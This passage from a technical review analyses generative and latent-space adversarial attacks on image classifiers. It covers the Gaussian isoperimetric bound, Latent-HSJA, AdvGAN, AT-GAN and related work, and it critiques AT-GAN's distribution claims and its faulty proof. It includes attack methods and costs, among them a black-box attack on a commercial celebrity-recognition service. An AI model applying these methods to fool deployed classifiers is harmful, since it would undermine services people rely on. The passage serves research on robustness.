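Following the local slope can also fail altogether, because a search may reach a point where every small step raises the loss even though a misclassified image lies a little further on. When this happens, Song and colleagues draw new starting noise. Buzhinsky and colleagues restart from other points near the same latent vector. They also tried DeepFool, a pixel-space method that chooses its step lengths to reach the decision boundary quickly, but it often diverged in latent space.

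### Errors usually lie close by

The third cause is a property of the Gaussian prior. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, build on a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Let $A$ be any set of latent vectors, and let $A_\eta$ contain every vector within a distance $\eta$ of some member of $A$. Write $\nu(A)$ for the probability that a random latent vector falls in $A$, and $\Phi(a)$ for the probability that a single standard Gaussian number is below $a$. The theorem then states that

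$$\text{if } \nu(A) = \Phi(a), \text{ then } \nu(A_\eta) \ge \Phi(a + \eta).$$

To apply this to a latent search, fix a source class and let $A$ be the set of latent vectors whose images the classifier mislabels. Suppose they make up 1% of all draws. Since $\Phi(-2.33) = 0.01$, we have $a = -2.33$. Choosing $\eta = 2.33$ gives

$$\nu(A_{2.33}) \ge \Phi(0) = 0.5.$$

At least half of all starts therefore have an error within a distance of 2.33, and at least 99% have one within 4.65. By comparison, a vector of 128 latent numbers has a typical length of 11.3, and two independent draws are about $\sqrt{2 \times 128} = 16$ apart.

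The distance from a starting vector to the nearest error grows slowly as errors become rarer. If one latent vector in a thousand gives an error, half of all starting vectors have an error within a distance of 3.09. If one in a million does, that distance is 4.75.

Suppose, for example, that the errors are exactly the vectors whose first number is above 2.33, which is true of 1% of draws. The first number is above 0 in half of all starts, and these need to move by at most 2.33 along that one coordinate. The other 127 numbers, which account for nearly all of the distance between two random vectors, can stay the same. A flat boundary like this one puts the errors as far as possible from a typical start. If the same 1% has any other shape, or lies in scattered pieces, the guarantee still holds and the errors may be closer.

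The bound of 2.33 doesn't change with the number of latent dimensions, but the distance between random latent vectors grows. With 512 dimensions, two random vectors are about 32 apart. Adding dimensions therefore makes the nearest error closer relative to the distance between random vectors.

Researchers had already applied the same kind of reasoning to pixels. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes a group of papers that treat adversarial examples as a natural consequence of ordinary test error. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proves such a result for any classifier of points on a high-dimensional sphere. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) considers photographs with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. If the classifier mislabels at least a share $\mu$ of the noisy images, the median distance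 from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most $-\sigma \Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, which is again 2.33 for $\sigma = 1$ and $\mu = 1\%$. In one example, a flat boundary would put an error at a distance of 0.246, and a PGD attack found one at 0.189.

With 128 latent numbers and the MNIST settings, a move of length 2.33 to one of these nearby errors raises the penalty by at most 5.3, less than the possible gain of 6.9. But the MNIST runs needed a particular wrong digit. If the 1% of errors is divided equally among the nine wrong digits, each gets 0.11%, and the distance for half of the starts rises to 3.06. A move of that length can raise the penalty by up to 8.5. The penalty could therefore block some targeted searches that would otherwise succeed, unless the classifier's starting confidence in the target was well below 0.001.

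The set $A$ also includes the generator's own failures, so the nearest point in it may not give an adversarial image at all.

### Distance to a different label

Fawzi and colleagues used the inequality for a different quantity, the distance from a latent vector to the nearest one whose image the classifier labels differently, whether or not the new label is correct. Their generator has no class input, so its latent space covers all the classes. Moving from a 3 to an 8 counts as a change of label even if the image really shows an 8.

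This makes the distances much shorter. With ten equally common classes, 90% of the latent space lies outside any given class, and half of all latent vectors lie within 0.36 of a change of label. This result doesn't depend on how smooth the generator is. It also holds for every classifier, including a perfect one, so a nearby change of label is not evidence that the classifier makes a mistake nearby.

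Fawzi and colleagues compared the bound with real classifiers, using generators with 100 latent numbers. They measured the distance in latent space within which a quarter of the generated images changed label. The bound for this distance is about 0.16. The measured distances were 0.061 to 0.066 for three networks trained on SVHN and 0.025 to 0.036 for three trained on CIFAR-10. The largest CIFAR-10 distance came from a network trained on PGD examples, so this training helped only a little in latent space. All these distances were found with an attack, so the true distances could be shorter.

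Real classifiers fall short of the bound partly because of the shape of their decision regions. Two classes divided by a single flat boundary reach the bound exactly, but when a region is split into many pieces, it has more boundary and more latent vectors lie close to it. Fawzi and colleagues illustrate this with two classes arranged like a checkerboard. By their formula, at least 63% of latent vectors in 100 dimensions lie within 0.01 of the other class, compared with less than 1% for a flat boundary through the middle of the space.

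### A search can still miss a nearby error

The inequality proves that an error exists within some distance but doesn't give its direction. This makes random search very inefficient, because almost every direction in a space with many dimensions is nearly parallel to the boundary. If a flat boundary is 2.33 away and there are 128 latent numbers, a random step typically moves towards it by less than a tenth of the step's length. With 5,000 random vectors at each distance, as in Zhao and colleagues' search, one error would be expected only at a distance of about 7.5. Buzhinsky and colleagues tried random latent noise on faces and scenes and found that it needed very many samples to find an error.

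A gradient does much better if the boundary is flat, because it then points straight at the boundary. But neither the classifier nor the generator is linear, so the gradient at the starting point may lead elsewhere. *Adversarial Spheres* notes that even PGD is not guaranteed to find the closest error, and that estimation noise made some networks look slightly more robust than the theoretical optimum. Many of Wang and colleagues' latent searches on MNIST failed, but the penalty and the step limit may both have contributed, so the failures don't show that no error was nearby.

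### Why add the penalty at all?

Song and colleagues added the penalty to keep the results varied, but they report no run without it, so it isn't clear how often searches would otherwise end at the same image. Such repeats are less likely because gradient steps are local, so searches with different starts tend to end in different places. But many searches could still end in one broad region that strongly resembles the target class if each had enough steps.

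With the penalty, the results are spread out because the starting noise is. If two searches start 16 apart and each moves every latent number by at most 0.24, each ends within 2.7 of its start, so the results are at least 10.6 apart. Wang and colleagues' objection is therefore right about a single search, which explores only a small part of the space, but repeated searches can start anywhere the prior allows.

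Staying close also helps keep the image in its source class. Song and colleagues expect a good generator to produce the requested class from most random vectors, so a small move from one of them should usually preserve the class. In an appendix, they argue that when a small latent change makes the classifier and generator disagree, the classifier is more likely to be at fault. For random linear functions with bounded, independent weights, they prove an upper bound on the average change per output that falls with the number of outputs and rises with the number of inputs. The bound is therefore lower for a generator, which turns a short list of numbers into a long one, than for a classifier, which does the opposite. They believe, but do not prove, that something similar holds for real networks. They acknowledge that the assumptions are strong, and their crowd workers still rejected about half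 of the adversarial 1s made against the certified networks.

### A source image as the reference point

Later methods search much larger latent spaces but still keep a reference point. StyleGAN2, a generator known for realistic faces, converts its random input into a list of 512 numbers that controls the image's style at 18 points in the network. An extended latent space, called $w^+$, allows a separate list at each point, for 9,216 numbers in all. Na, Ji and Kim (2022) use this space in *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* to attack classifiers that return only their top label.

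Latent-HSJA needs a source image, which shows the person that viewers should see, and a target image, which the classifier already assigns to the target class. An encoder network converts both into latent vectors. The search starts at the target's vector and moves towards the source's, and the generated image keeps the target label throughout. The search chooses each move with HopSkipJump, an earlier black-box attack on pixels. HopSkipJump finds the decision boundary by repeatedly halving an interval and estimates the boundary's direction from the labels of nearby points.

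The search starts far from its reference point, the source image, and is meant to end as close to it as possible. The success rate is always 100%, because the starting image already has the target label and every step keeps it. Results differ only in how closely the final image resembles the source after a given number of queries.

Na and colleagues trained classifiers on celebrity photographs to recognise 307 people or to tell men from women, and ran 100 attacks with up to 20,000 queries each. They compared their method with the original HopSkipJump using two automatic measures. SIM is a similarity score for faces, where higher means a closer match, and LPIPS estimates how different two images look, so lower is better. The table gives the results for the network that recognised people, which had an accuracy of 87.82%.

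| Queries | SIM, pixel search | SIM, latent search | LPIPS, pixel search | LPIPS, latent search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.538 | 0.665 | 0.313 | 0.164 |
| 1,000 | 0.569 | 0.719 | 0.287 | 0.119 |
| 5,000 | 0.728 | 0.797 | 0.132 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.821 | 0.811 | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| 20,000 | 0.895 | 0.819 | 0.029 | 0.049 |

With few queries, the latent search does better than the pixel search because it changes whole features of the face and avoids the visible noise of an unfinished pixel attack. By 20,000 queries, the pixel search is better on both measures. The comparison also favours the latent search, because its scores compare the final image with the encoder's reconstruction of the source photograph rather than the photograph itself, and so ignore any likeness lost in the reconstruction.

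The method also worked on a commercial service from Clarifai that recognises more than 10,000 celebrities. Over five attacks of about 20,000 queries each, SIM averaged 0.694 and LPIPS averaged 0.125, both worse than for the researchers' own classifier. At Clarifai's price of $0.001 per query, each attack costs about $20.

In another experiment in the same paper, Na and colleagues generated random faces, with no source image, and recorded the names that the classifier gave them. A generator trained on a different collection of faces produced matches for 183 of the 307 people after 1,000 queries and for 305 after 80,000, so it is easy to find an image with almost any label. But Na and colleagues point out that such a face may resemble the person named, in which case it isn't adversarial. Keeping the image close to a source is meant to rule this out, but it doesn't always work. Some final images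 were unusable even though their latent vectors were close to the source's.

### Changes inside the generator

A generator processes the latent vector through a series of layers, and an attacker can change the numbers that pass between them. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) did this with BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet, in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*. Changes in early layers affect coarse features such as the shape of a building, and changes in late layers affect fine ones such as the texture of its bricks. When they made changes at every layer to change an image's label from "volcano" to "goldfish", the sky darkened, lava erupted and a rocky outcrop appeared in the foreground.

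Dunn and colleagues start with a randomly generated image that the classifier labels correctly. They follow the gradient to find changes that produce a randomly chosen target label, and they limit the total size of those changes. The limit starts low and rises until the classifier gives that label. Some numbers inside the network vary much more than others, so the method scales each change by the usual variation of the number it affects.

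They then asked five people to vote on each image. For each classifier and choice of layers, the judges saw about 192 unaltered images and rejected about 53 because BigGAN had failed to show the intended class. The next table gives the average size of the change needed to produce the target label, so a larger number means a more robust classifier. Only figures in the same column are directly comparable.

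| Classifier | First six layers | Middle six | Last six | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ordinary training | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 97 | 22 | 24 | 36 |
| ResNet50, trained on PGD examples | 33 | 21 | 141 | 36 |
| ResNet50, trained on FGSM examples | 29 | 22 | 102 | 35 |

Training against pixel perturbations made ResNet50 far more robust to fine changes and far less robust to coarse ones. Dunn and colleagues suggest that a classifier trained this way has to depend more on coarse features, so changing them impairs its performance more.

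The last column also provides a check on the search. Changing only the middle six layers is a special case of changing all layers, so the smallest sufficient change to all layers cannot be larger than the smallest for the middle six. For three of the four classifiers, however, the search found larger changes when it could alter all layers, such as 36 compared with 22 for EfficientNet-B4. The averages may cover somewhat different images, but gaps of this size suggest that the search often missed the nearest error.

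### When the distance is the result

A search that favours nearby errors gives a skewed sample of all the errors a classifier makes. For a researcher who wants to measure robustness, however, the nearest error is the right one to look for, since its distance is the measurement. Buzhinsky and colleagues define several measures of this kind. They start from random noise that leaves the prior unchanged:

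$$z' = \frac{z + s\,w}{\sqrt{1 + s^2}},$$

where $w$ is a fresh draw from the prior and $s$ sets the strength of the noise. Adding $sw$ alone would give longer vectors than the generator saw in training, and the division corrects for this. At $s = 0$ the vector stays the same, and as $s$ grows it becomes an unrelated draw.

One measure is the share of such noisy vectors whose images still get the right label. In the adversarial version, a search replaces the random draw. It first multiplies $z$ by $1/\sqrt{1+s^2}$, which shortens it by about 11% for $s = 0.5$, and then looks for the shortest addition that causes an error. Each time PGD finds an error, the next run searches within a smaller radius. The average length of the shortest additions found is one measure of robustness. Another is the share of images for which the search finds no error within a fixed distance.

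Buzhinsky and colleagues trained a separate generator for each class, so they could count an error whenever a classifier's answer differed from the class the generator was meant to produce. They tested five classifiers on each of three datasets: MNIST digits, CelebA faces, and LSUN images of bedrooms and churches. The table roughly compares their results with the isoperimetric bound. It lists their scaled distances for $s = 0.5$, converted back to ordinary distances, and the bound calculated from each classifier's error rate on generated images without an attack.

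| Images | Latent numbers | Errors without an attack | Bound for half of starts | Average distance found | Typical distance between two draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 64 | 1.5–2.3% | 2.0–2.2 | 2.4–2.8 | 11 |
| CelebA | 511 | 1.8–5.1% | 1.6–2.1 | 1.3–1.5 | 32 |
| LSUN | 511 | 1.0–2.9% | 1.9–2.3 | 1.1–1.5 | 32 |

In every case, the search found errors at a small fraction of the distance between two random draws. The distances are shorter than the bound on faces and scenes, and somewhat longer on MNIST. The MNIST result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the search starts from the shrunken vector, the table gives averages while the bound is on the median, and PGD may miss the nearest error.

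The measures also rank classifiers differently from tests on pixels. On faces and scenes, classifiers that were more accurate on real images tended to have more distant latent errors, but those that were more robust to small pixel changes did not. This fits Dunn and colleagues' results for coarse features, although Buzhinsky and colleagues used small networks and trained the robust ones with random noise instead of adversarial examples.

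A short latent distance does not reliably show that a classifier has made a mistake. With $s = 0.5$, about half of the altered faces contained visible flaws, even though their latent vectors were more likely under the generator's prior than the originals. On MNIST, the search often moved vectors into regions where the generator had never been trained. Buzhinsky and colleagues warn that an imprecise search overestimates robustness, and that this may have led them to rank some of their classifiers incorrectly.

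## Can a generator be trained to make adversarial images from any noise?

A latent search has to start again for every image. An attacker who wants many images can train a network once so that its ordinary outputs fool the classifier. The first such networks altered a picture that the attacker supplied. Wang and colleagues then trained one, AT-GAN, that needs only random noise and a class label. They claimed that its outputs are free of the constraints on earlier attacks and follow the distribution of real images. AT-GAN does fool classifiers at a high rate, but neither claim holds as stated.

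### Networks that alter a given picture

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a network $g$ that takes an image $x$ and returns an altered image that the attacked classifier $f$ should assign to a target class. Each target class has its own network, and the classifier stays fixed throughout. Training minimises the sum, over many images, of

$$\beta\, L_2(g(x), x) + L_2\big(f(g(x)),\, r(f(x))\big),$$

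where $L_2$ grows with the Euclidean distance between its two arguments. The first term keeps the altered image close to the original. The second compares the classifier's confidences on the altered image with a list $r(f(x))$ that describes the desired answer. To make this list, Baluja and Fischer take the classifier's confidences on the original, raise the target class to 1.5 times the highest of them and rescale the result to add up to 1. If the classifier ranks a picture as 3, then 8, then 5, a network with target 7 should change the ranking to 7, 3, 8, 5. The training needs no labels, because the list comes from the classifier itself.

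The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. Baluja and Fischer tried three network designs on MNIST. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.001 raised their success rates from 62–69% to 89–96% but made the digits less faithful to the originals. One design's alterations produced the target label 82.5% of the time on the classifier it had trained against, but only 7.7% to 28.9% of the time on four others.

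An ImageNet experiment compared networks that redraw the whole picture with networks that compute a change and add it to the original. The redrawing networks adapted their changes to each picture and produced the target label for 57% to 92% of images, depending on the design and the target. The adding networks managed 43% to 86% for binoculars, soccer balls and zebras, but almost never succeeded for volcanoes. They also learned to ignore most of the input and add nearly the same pattern to every picture. One of them put a faint piece of a soccer ball in the lower left corner each time. An attacker could store such a pattern and add it to pictures without running the network.

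AdvGAN, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, adds a discriminator. Its generator $G$ takes an image $x$ and returns a perturbation $G(x)$, and the discriminator tries to tell $x + G(x)$ from real images. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x \max(0,\ \|G(x)\|_2 - c).$$

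$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ falls as the classifier's output gets closer to the target class, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}$ is the standard GAN loss, which uses a discriminator, and the last term penalises perturbations whose norm exceeds $c$. On MNIST, with pixel changes limited to 0.3, the success rate was 98.3%. It fell to 91.1% without the discriminator and to 86.2% with a loss similar to Baluja and Fischer's.

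After training, AdvGAN makes 1,000 adversarial images in less than 0.01 seconds, without access to the classifier. Xiao and colleagues also adapted it to black-box attacks. They attacked a substitute classifier, as Papernot and colleagues did, and kept retraining it on the real classifier's outputs for the generator's latest images. The attacks succeeded 78.5% to 94.0% of the time on five classifiers, compared with 10.3% to 87.3% when they trained the substitute only once, on ordinary images.

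Fifty workers compared 100 ImageNet-style photographs with versions altered by AdvGAN, and chose the altered one as more realistic 49.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing. But no pixel had changed by more than 0.01, and people would struggle to see a change that small whatever network produced it. AdvGAN is also still a perturbation attack, and training against perturbations works well against it. For example, Mądry and colleagues' public MNIST classifier still classified 88.93% of AdvGAN's images correctly.

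### AT-GAN's two stages

Wang and colleagues removed the input picture. Their first stage trains an ordinary generator $G$ that takes noise $z$ and a class $y$. It combines the AC-GAN with a Wasserstein GAN, a variant in which the discriminator $D$ gives each image a realism score instead of a probability. The generator minimises

$$L_G = \mathbb{E}_z\big[H(c(G(z, y)),\, y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_z\big[D(G(z, y))\big].$$

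Here $c$ is the auxiliary classifier, and $H$ is the cross-entropy, which equals minus the logarithm of the confidence in the given label. The first term falls as $c$'s confidence in the requested class rises, and the second falls as the discriminator's score rises.

The second stage starts with an exact copy of the generator, $G_a$. The original generator and the attacked classifier $f$ stay fixed, the discriminator drops out, and only the copy continues to learn. It has two losses:

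$$L_a = \mathbb{E}_z\big[H(f(G_a(z, y)),\, y_{\text{target}})\big],$$

$$L_d = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\|G(z, y) + \rho - G_a(z, y)\|_2\big].$$

$L_a$ is low when the attacked classifier predicts the target class. $L_d$ is low when the copy's image is close to the original generator's image for the same noise and class, with a little random noise $\rho$ added. Training minimises $\alpha L_a + \beta L_d$, with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ on MNIST and $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 2$ on CelebA. For an untargeted attack, the wrong class with the highest score replaces the target class.

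To make an adversarial image, the attacker then draws fresh noise, picks a class and runs the copy once.

### How often it fools the classifier

Wang and colleagues compared AT-GAN with Song and colleagues' latent search and with PGD on MNIST, CelebA and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of clothing. The table shows each method's success rate on each dataset, averaged over all the classifiers, some with ordinary training and some with adversarial training. An image counts as a success if the classifier mislabels it, with no human check.

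| Images | Classifiers | AT-GAN | Lowest for AT-GAN | Latent search | PGD | Latent search beats AT-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 97.3% | 90.0% | 70.6% | 75.8% | never |
| Fashion-MNIST | 16 | 94.8% | 88.9% | 84.0% | 72.7% | 3 times |
| CelebA | 12 | 97.7% | 95.8% | 90.6% | 35.3% | 2 times |

On Fashion-MNIST, the latent search did best against two networks trained on FGSM examples (96.7% to 92.7% and 95.6% to 88.9%) and one trained on adversarial examples taken from other networks (96.6% to 93.9%). On CelebA, it did best against only two networks, both with ordinary training, by 1.6 and 0.8 points. PGD did best against several other networks with ordinary training, and often reached 100% against them.

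AT-GAN's lead over PGD is largest on classifiers trained to resist PGD. It fooled one such MNIST network with 91.4% of its images, compared with 5.9% for PGD. But PGD could change each pixel by at most 0.3 on MNIST and 0.015 on CelebA, while AT-GAN had no fixed limit.

AT-GAN's training can also reward images of the wrong class. If the generator is given the label 3 and rewarded whenever the classifier outputs 8, it could reduce $L_a$ by drawing an 8. $L_d$ discourages this, but nobody measured how well. Wang and colleagues inspected sample images themselves and marked the unrealistic ones, which included some of AT-GAN's. The share of true adversarial images may therefore be lower than the success rates in the table.

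AT-GAN made 1,000 MNIST images in 0.2 seconds, while the latent search took at least 2.5 minutes. These times exclude training the generators. AT-GAN must repeat its second stage of training for each new classifier an attacker wants to fool, whereas the latent search can reuse one generator for all of them.

AT-GAN's images transfer well only to classifiers with ordinary training. Wang and colleagues made images to fool one network, then tested them on a second network with a different design. The next table shows the share that the second network mislabelled.

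| Images | Training of the second network | AT-GAN | Latent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 65.3% | 23.8% |
| MNIST | on PGD examples | 17.2% | 20.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | ordinary | 58.0% | 39.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | on PGD examples | 15.2% | 30.3% |
| CelebA | ordinary | 63.7% | 9.6% |
| CelebA | on PGD examples | 17.6% | 38.8% |

The latent search does better than AT-GAN against PGD-trained networks on all three datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, AT-GAN's 15.2% is only about 5 points above the PGD-trained network's error on real pictures. Wang and colleagues suggest that less realistic images may transfer more easily, which could explain the latent search's results, but they did not test this.

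### Is AT-GAN "non-constrained"?

Wang and colleagues call AT-GAN's outputs "non-constrained adversarial examples" and define them as

$$\mathcal{A}_n = \{G_a(z) \in \mathcal{X} \mid o(G_a(z)) \ne f(G_a(z))\},$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of legal images and $o$ gives the correct label. They state that $\mathcal{A}_n$ contains every unrestricted adversarial example. This relies on the noise limit that they added to Song and colleagues' definition. Without that limit, AT-GAN's realistic successes are a subset of the unrestricted examples.

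The inclusion doesn't follow from their definitions either. $\mathcal{A}_n$ contains only images that one generator can produce, so it need not contain a slightly altered test photograph or an image from a different generator.

In the second stage of training, $L_d$ constrains each output by comparing it, pixel by pixel, with the original generator's image for the same noise. If we call that image $x$, AT-GAN's loss has the same form as Baluja and Fischer's, with one term that keeps the output near $x$ and another that changes the classifier's answer. In effect, AT-GAN trains a single network to both generate an image and perturb it. Wang and colleagues begin their derivation by assuming that every adversarial example lies within $\epsilon$ of some benign image, and they note that for very large $\beta$ their objective resembles that of a perturbation attack.

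This constraint favours small changes where they are enough, but it permits very large ones. With the MNIST weights, raising the confidence in the target class from 0.001 to 1 lowers $\alpha L_a$ by $2 \times 6.9 = 13.8$. Since $\beta = 1$, an output could move a Euclidean distance of up to 13.8 from the original generator's image before the total loss rose above its starting value. This is the same distance as changing each of a digit's 784 pixels by $13.8/\sqrt{784} \approx 0.49$. PGD's limit of 0.3 per pixel allows a distance of up to 8.4. Wang and colleagues don't report how far the outputs moved, though they observe that their targeted digits differ in shape from the originals.

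AT-GAN criticizes the latent search for tying each result to its starting noise, but its own outputs have a similar tie, measured in pixels instead of latent numbers. This could make some changes harder. A small move in latent space can tilt a whole stroke of a digit, while $L_d$ penalizes every pixel that the tilted stroke leaves or enters.

### Do the outputs follow the distribution of real images?

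Wang and colleagues also claim that AT-GAN learns a distribution of adversarial examples very close to that of real data. Their own error rates show that this is false for images paired with labels.

Let $P$ be the distribution of real images paired with their correct labels, and let $Q$ be the distribution of AT-GAN's images paired with the labels requested from the generator. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event:

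$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \sup_E |P(E) - Q(E)|.$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same thing. Since it is the largest difference over all events, any single event gives a lower bound. Take the event that the classifier's answer differs from the label that comes with the image, $E = \{(x, y) : f(x) \ne y\}$. For the first MNIST classifier with ordinary training, the error on real images is 0.9%, so $P(E) = 0.009$. AT-GAN's success rate is 98.7%, so $Q(E) = 0.987$. Therefore

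$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) \ge 0.987 - 0.009 = 0.978.$$

Someone who receives one labelled image, equally likely to be real or from AT-GAN, could run the classifier and guess "AT-GAN" whenever its answer differs from the label. This guess would be right 98.9% of the time. The same calculation gives a bound of at least 0.80 for each of the 44 classifiers in the comparison.

The bound concerns pairs, and the images alone could in principle have the right distribution. For instance, a generator that drew perfect 8s when asked for 3s, and perfect 3s when asked for 8s, could match the real images exactly while every label was wrong. Its images would then not be adversarial. Suppose instead that people see the requested class in a share $v$ of AT-GAN's images. At least $v - 0.013$ of the images are then ones on which the classifier and people disagree, compared with 0.009 of real images. The distributions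 of the images themselves must differ by at least

$$(v - 0.013) - 0.009 = v - 0.022.$$

If $v$ were 90%, the distance would be at least 0.878. The more often AT-GAN does what an attacker wants, the further its images are from the real distribution.

This limit applies to every generator whose outputs mostly fool an accurate classifier, even if the images look real. If a generator produced only genuine photographs that the classifier mislabels, the distance would still be 0.991 for a classifier with an error of 0.9%, because every output would be one of the rare cases that the classifier gets wrong.

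Wang and colleagues support their claim with a theorem. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 only for identical distributions and is infinite if the first distribution produces things that the second never does. Write $p_a$ for the distribution of AT-GAN's images and $p_g$ for that of the original generator. Their Theorem 1 states that

$$\text{if } \max_{z, y} L_d(z, y) < \epsilon, \text{ then } \mathrm{KL}(p_a \,\|\, p_g) \to 0 \text{ as } \epsilon \to 0.$$

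They combine this with a second theorem, under which an ideally trained original generator matches the real data, and conclude that $p_a \approx p_g = p_{\text{data}}$. If these distributions were equal for each class, the classifier would mislabel 0.9% of AT-GAN's images instead of 98.7%. Sorting the labelled images into right and wrong answers can only lower the KL divergence, and even after this sorting the reported rates give

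$$0.987 \log \frac{0.987}{0.009} + 0.013 \log \frac{0.013}{0.991} \approx 4.6,$$

which is far from 0.

The proof fails at one step. The theorem assumes that the two generators' images are close for every noise vector, but the proof instead assumes that their probability densities are close at every point, which doesn't follow. For example, if one generator always outputs 0 and the other always outputs $\epsilon$, their outputs are only $\epsilon$ apart, but the KL divergence is infinite for every $\epsilon > 0$ because the outputs never coincide. Image generators can behave the same way. Their latent vectors usually have far fewer entries than the images have pixels, so their outputs form a thin surface in the space of all images, and a slight shift can separate two such surfaces almost everywhere.

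Small pixel distances imply that a third measure, the Wasserstein distance, is also small. This is the smallest average distance that one generator's images would have to move to turn into the other's. It is at most the average of $\|G(z, y) - G_a(z, y)\|$, because each image can be moved to the one the other generator makes from the same noise. The total variation distance can still be near 1 when the Wasserstein distance is small. For example, adversarial perturbations move images only slightly but change almost every answer.

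Wang and colleagues' other evidence comes from plots of 5,000 real images mixed with 5,000 adversarial ones from each attack. They made the plots with t-SNE, a method that arranges images on a flat map so that similar ones tend to lie close together. The ten classes formed separate clusters in the plot for AT-GAN, as they do for real images alone, but overlapped in the plots for the other attacks.

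The t-SNE plots indicate that AT-GAN's images of a class resemble other images of that class more than images of other classes, which is some evidence that their labels are valid. The plots can't establish that two distributions match, because t-SNE is designed to preserve which images are neighbours, not how common each kind of image is. If AT-GAN produced only rare kinds of 3, they might still appear in the cluster of 3s. The plots also don't show a difference that the attacked classifier responds to almost every time.

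### Keeping the discriminator

Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) independently developed a similar method in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, a year before their work on BigGAN's inner layers. They kept the discriminator during the attack stage and left out the pixel distance, so the output for a given noise vector can change completely as long as it still looks real and shows the requested class. They count any recognisable image as a possible adversarial example, even an unrealistic one.

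For an untargeted attack, they add the loss

$$l_{\text{attack}} = f(\hat x)_y - \max_{k \ne y} f(\hat x)_k,$$

where $\hat x$ is the generated image and $f(\hat x)_k$ the classifier's score for class $k$. It is negative when some wrong class scores higher than the requested class $y$. A targeted version compares the target class with the best of the others.

Simply adding this to the ordinary GAN loss ruined the training. Dunn and colleagues measured the angle between the gradients of the two losses at each step and found that they came to point in almost opposite directions. They reason that making an image adversarial probably makes it less realistic. The total variation bound gives another reason for the conflict. The ordinary GAN loss is lowest when the generator matches the real data, and such a generator rarely fools an accurate classifier. Even if every image looked real, a good enough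 discriminator could still penalize the generator for producing an unusual mixture of them.

They reduced the conflict in three ways. First, they trained the generator normally before adding the attack. Second, they replaced the sum of the losses with a product,

$$s(l_{\text{ordinary}}) \cdot s(l_{\text{attack}}), \qquad s(l) = \begin{cases} 1 + e^{l} & \text{if } l \le 0, \\ 2 + l & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

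Once the classifier is clearly wrong, $l_{\text{attack}}$ is well below 0 and $s(l_{\text{attack}})$ is almost flat, so the generator gains little by making the same image even more strongly misclassified. Third, they used this combined loss in a random 10% of training steps and the ordinary loss in the rest. Without this measure, the share of misclassified images rose to almost 100%, but the images became noticeably unrealistic.

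Unlike Wang and colleagues, they paid workers to label the results. Their main test was against Kolter and Wong's certified MNIST network. Workers saw the requested digit in 80% of the images from the untargeted attack, compared with 88.8% for Song and colleagues' attack on the same network. Both figures cover only images that the classifier mislabelled. Against a network with ordinary training, the figure was 90%.

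Before the attack stage, the same generator also produced misclassified digits, though far less often. Workers saw the requested digit in only 66% of them, so about a third of these errors came from the generator rather than the classifier. The attack stage raised both the number of misclassified images and the share of them that were true adversarial examples.

The attack stage had little effect on how real the images looked. When workers were shown one generated digit among nine real ones, they failed to pick it out about 50% of the time after the attack stage and 53% before it. Guessing would miss it 90% of the time, so the original generator was already far from perfect. When shown one generated and one real digit, workers mistook the generated one for the real one 24% of the time, compared with 21.8% for Song and colleagues.

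To check that the generator hadn't memorised and perturbed training images, Dunn and colleagues chose ten outputs that looked like the training digits and compared each with its nearest training image. In every pair, at least one pixel differed by 0.838 or more, whereas typical perturbations in the literature they cite change pixels by at most about 0.1. An ordinary generator's outputs would probably be a similar distance from the training images, so this check rules out memorisation but doesn't measure how far the attack stage moved the images.

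They criticise AT-GAN's $L_d$ for giving neither free choice of images nor a guaranteed distance from a realistic one. They are right about the distance, since $L_d$ penalises an average and sets no maximum. The criticism about free choice goes too far if it means that AT-GAN can't produce unrestricted examples, because any realistic misclassified image qualifies. Their stronger criticism is that Wang and colleagues assumed full label validity instead of measuring it. Checking validity can change the results a lot. Dunn and colleagues report that the success rate of a similar MNIST generator by Sharif and colleagues fell from 8.34% to 0.83% after the removal of digits that people probably couldn't read.

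Their own results don't include how often a random noise vector yields an adversarial image. For each pair of requested digit and target, they generated images until they had 200 misclassified ones or 100 seconds had passed. They never got a 0 that the classifier took for a 1. The 80% is the label validity of only the misclassified images, so it doesn't show what share of all noise vectors work.

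Dunn and colleagues estimate that the trained generator is 400 to 2,000 times faster than the latent search. They compare one pass through the generator with the search's 100 to 500 steps, each of which runs forwards and backwards through two networks. This comparison, too, leaves out training. The attack stage against Kolter and Wong's network took 45,000 steps of 100 images each, or 4.5 million generated images. With that many images, the latent search could be run 9,000 to 45,000 times. By this rough count, training saves computation only for an attacker who wants thousands of images.

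The method also worked on a BigGAN model that others had already trained on ImageNet. After at most 40 steps of the attack stage, ResNet-152, an ImageNet classifier, mislabelled more than 99% of BigGAN's images. Targeted attacks were harder and typically needed about 100 steps before 10% of the images received the target label. The Inception Score, an automatic measure of image quality, typically fell from 70 to about 12. Part of this fall may be because the score relies on another ImageNet classifier, which the images could also fool. No workers labelled these images, so the results don't show how many still depict the requested class.

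### Later trained generators

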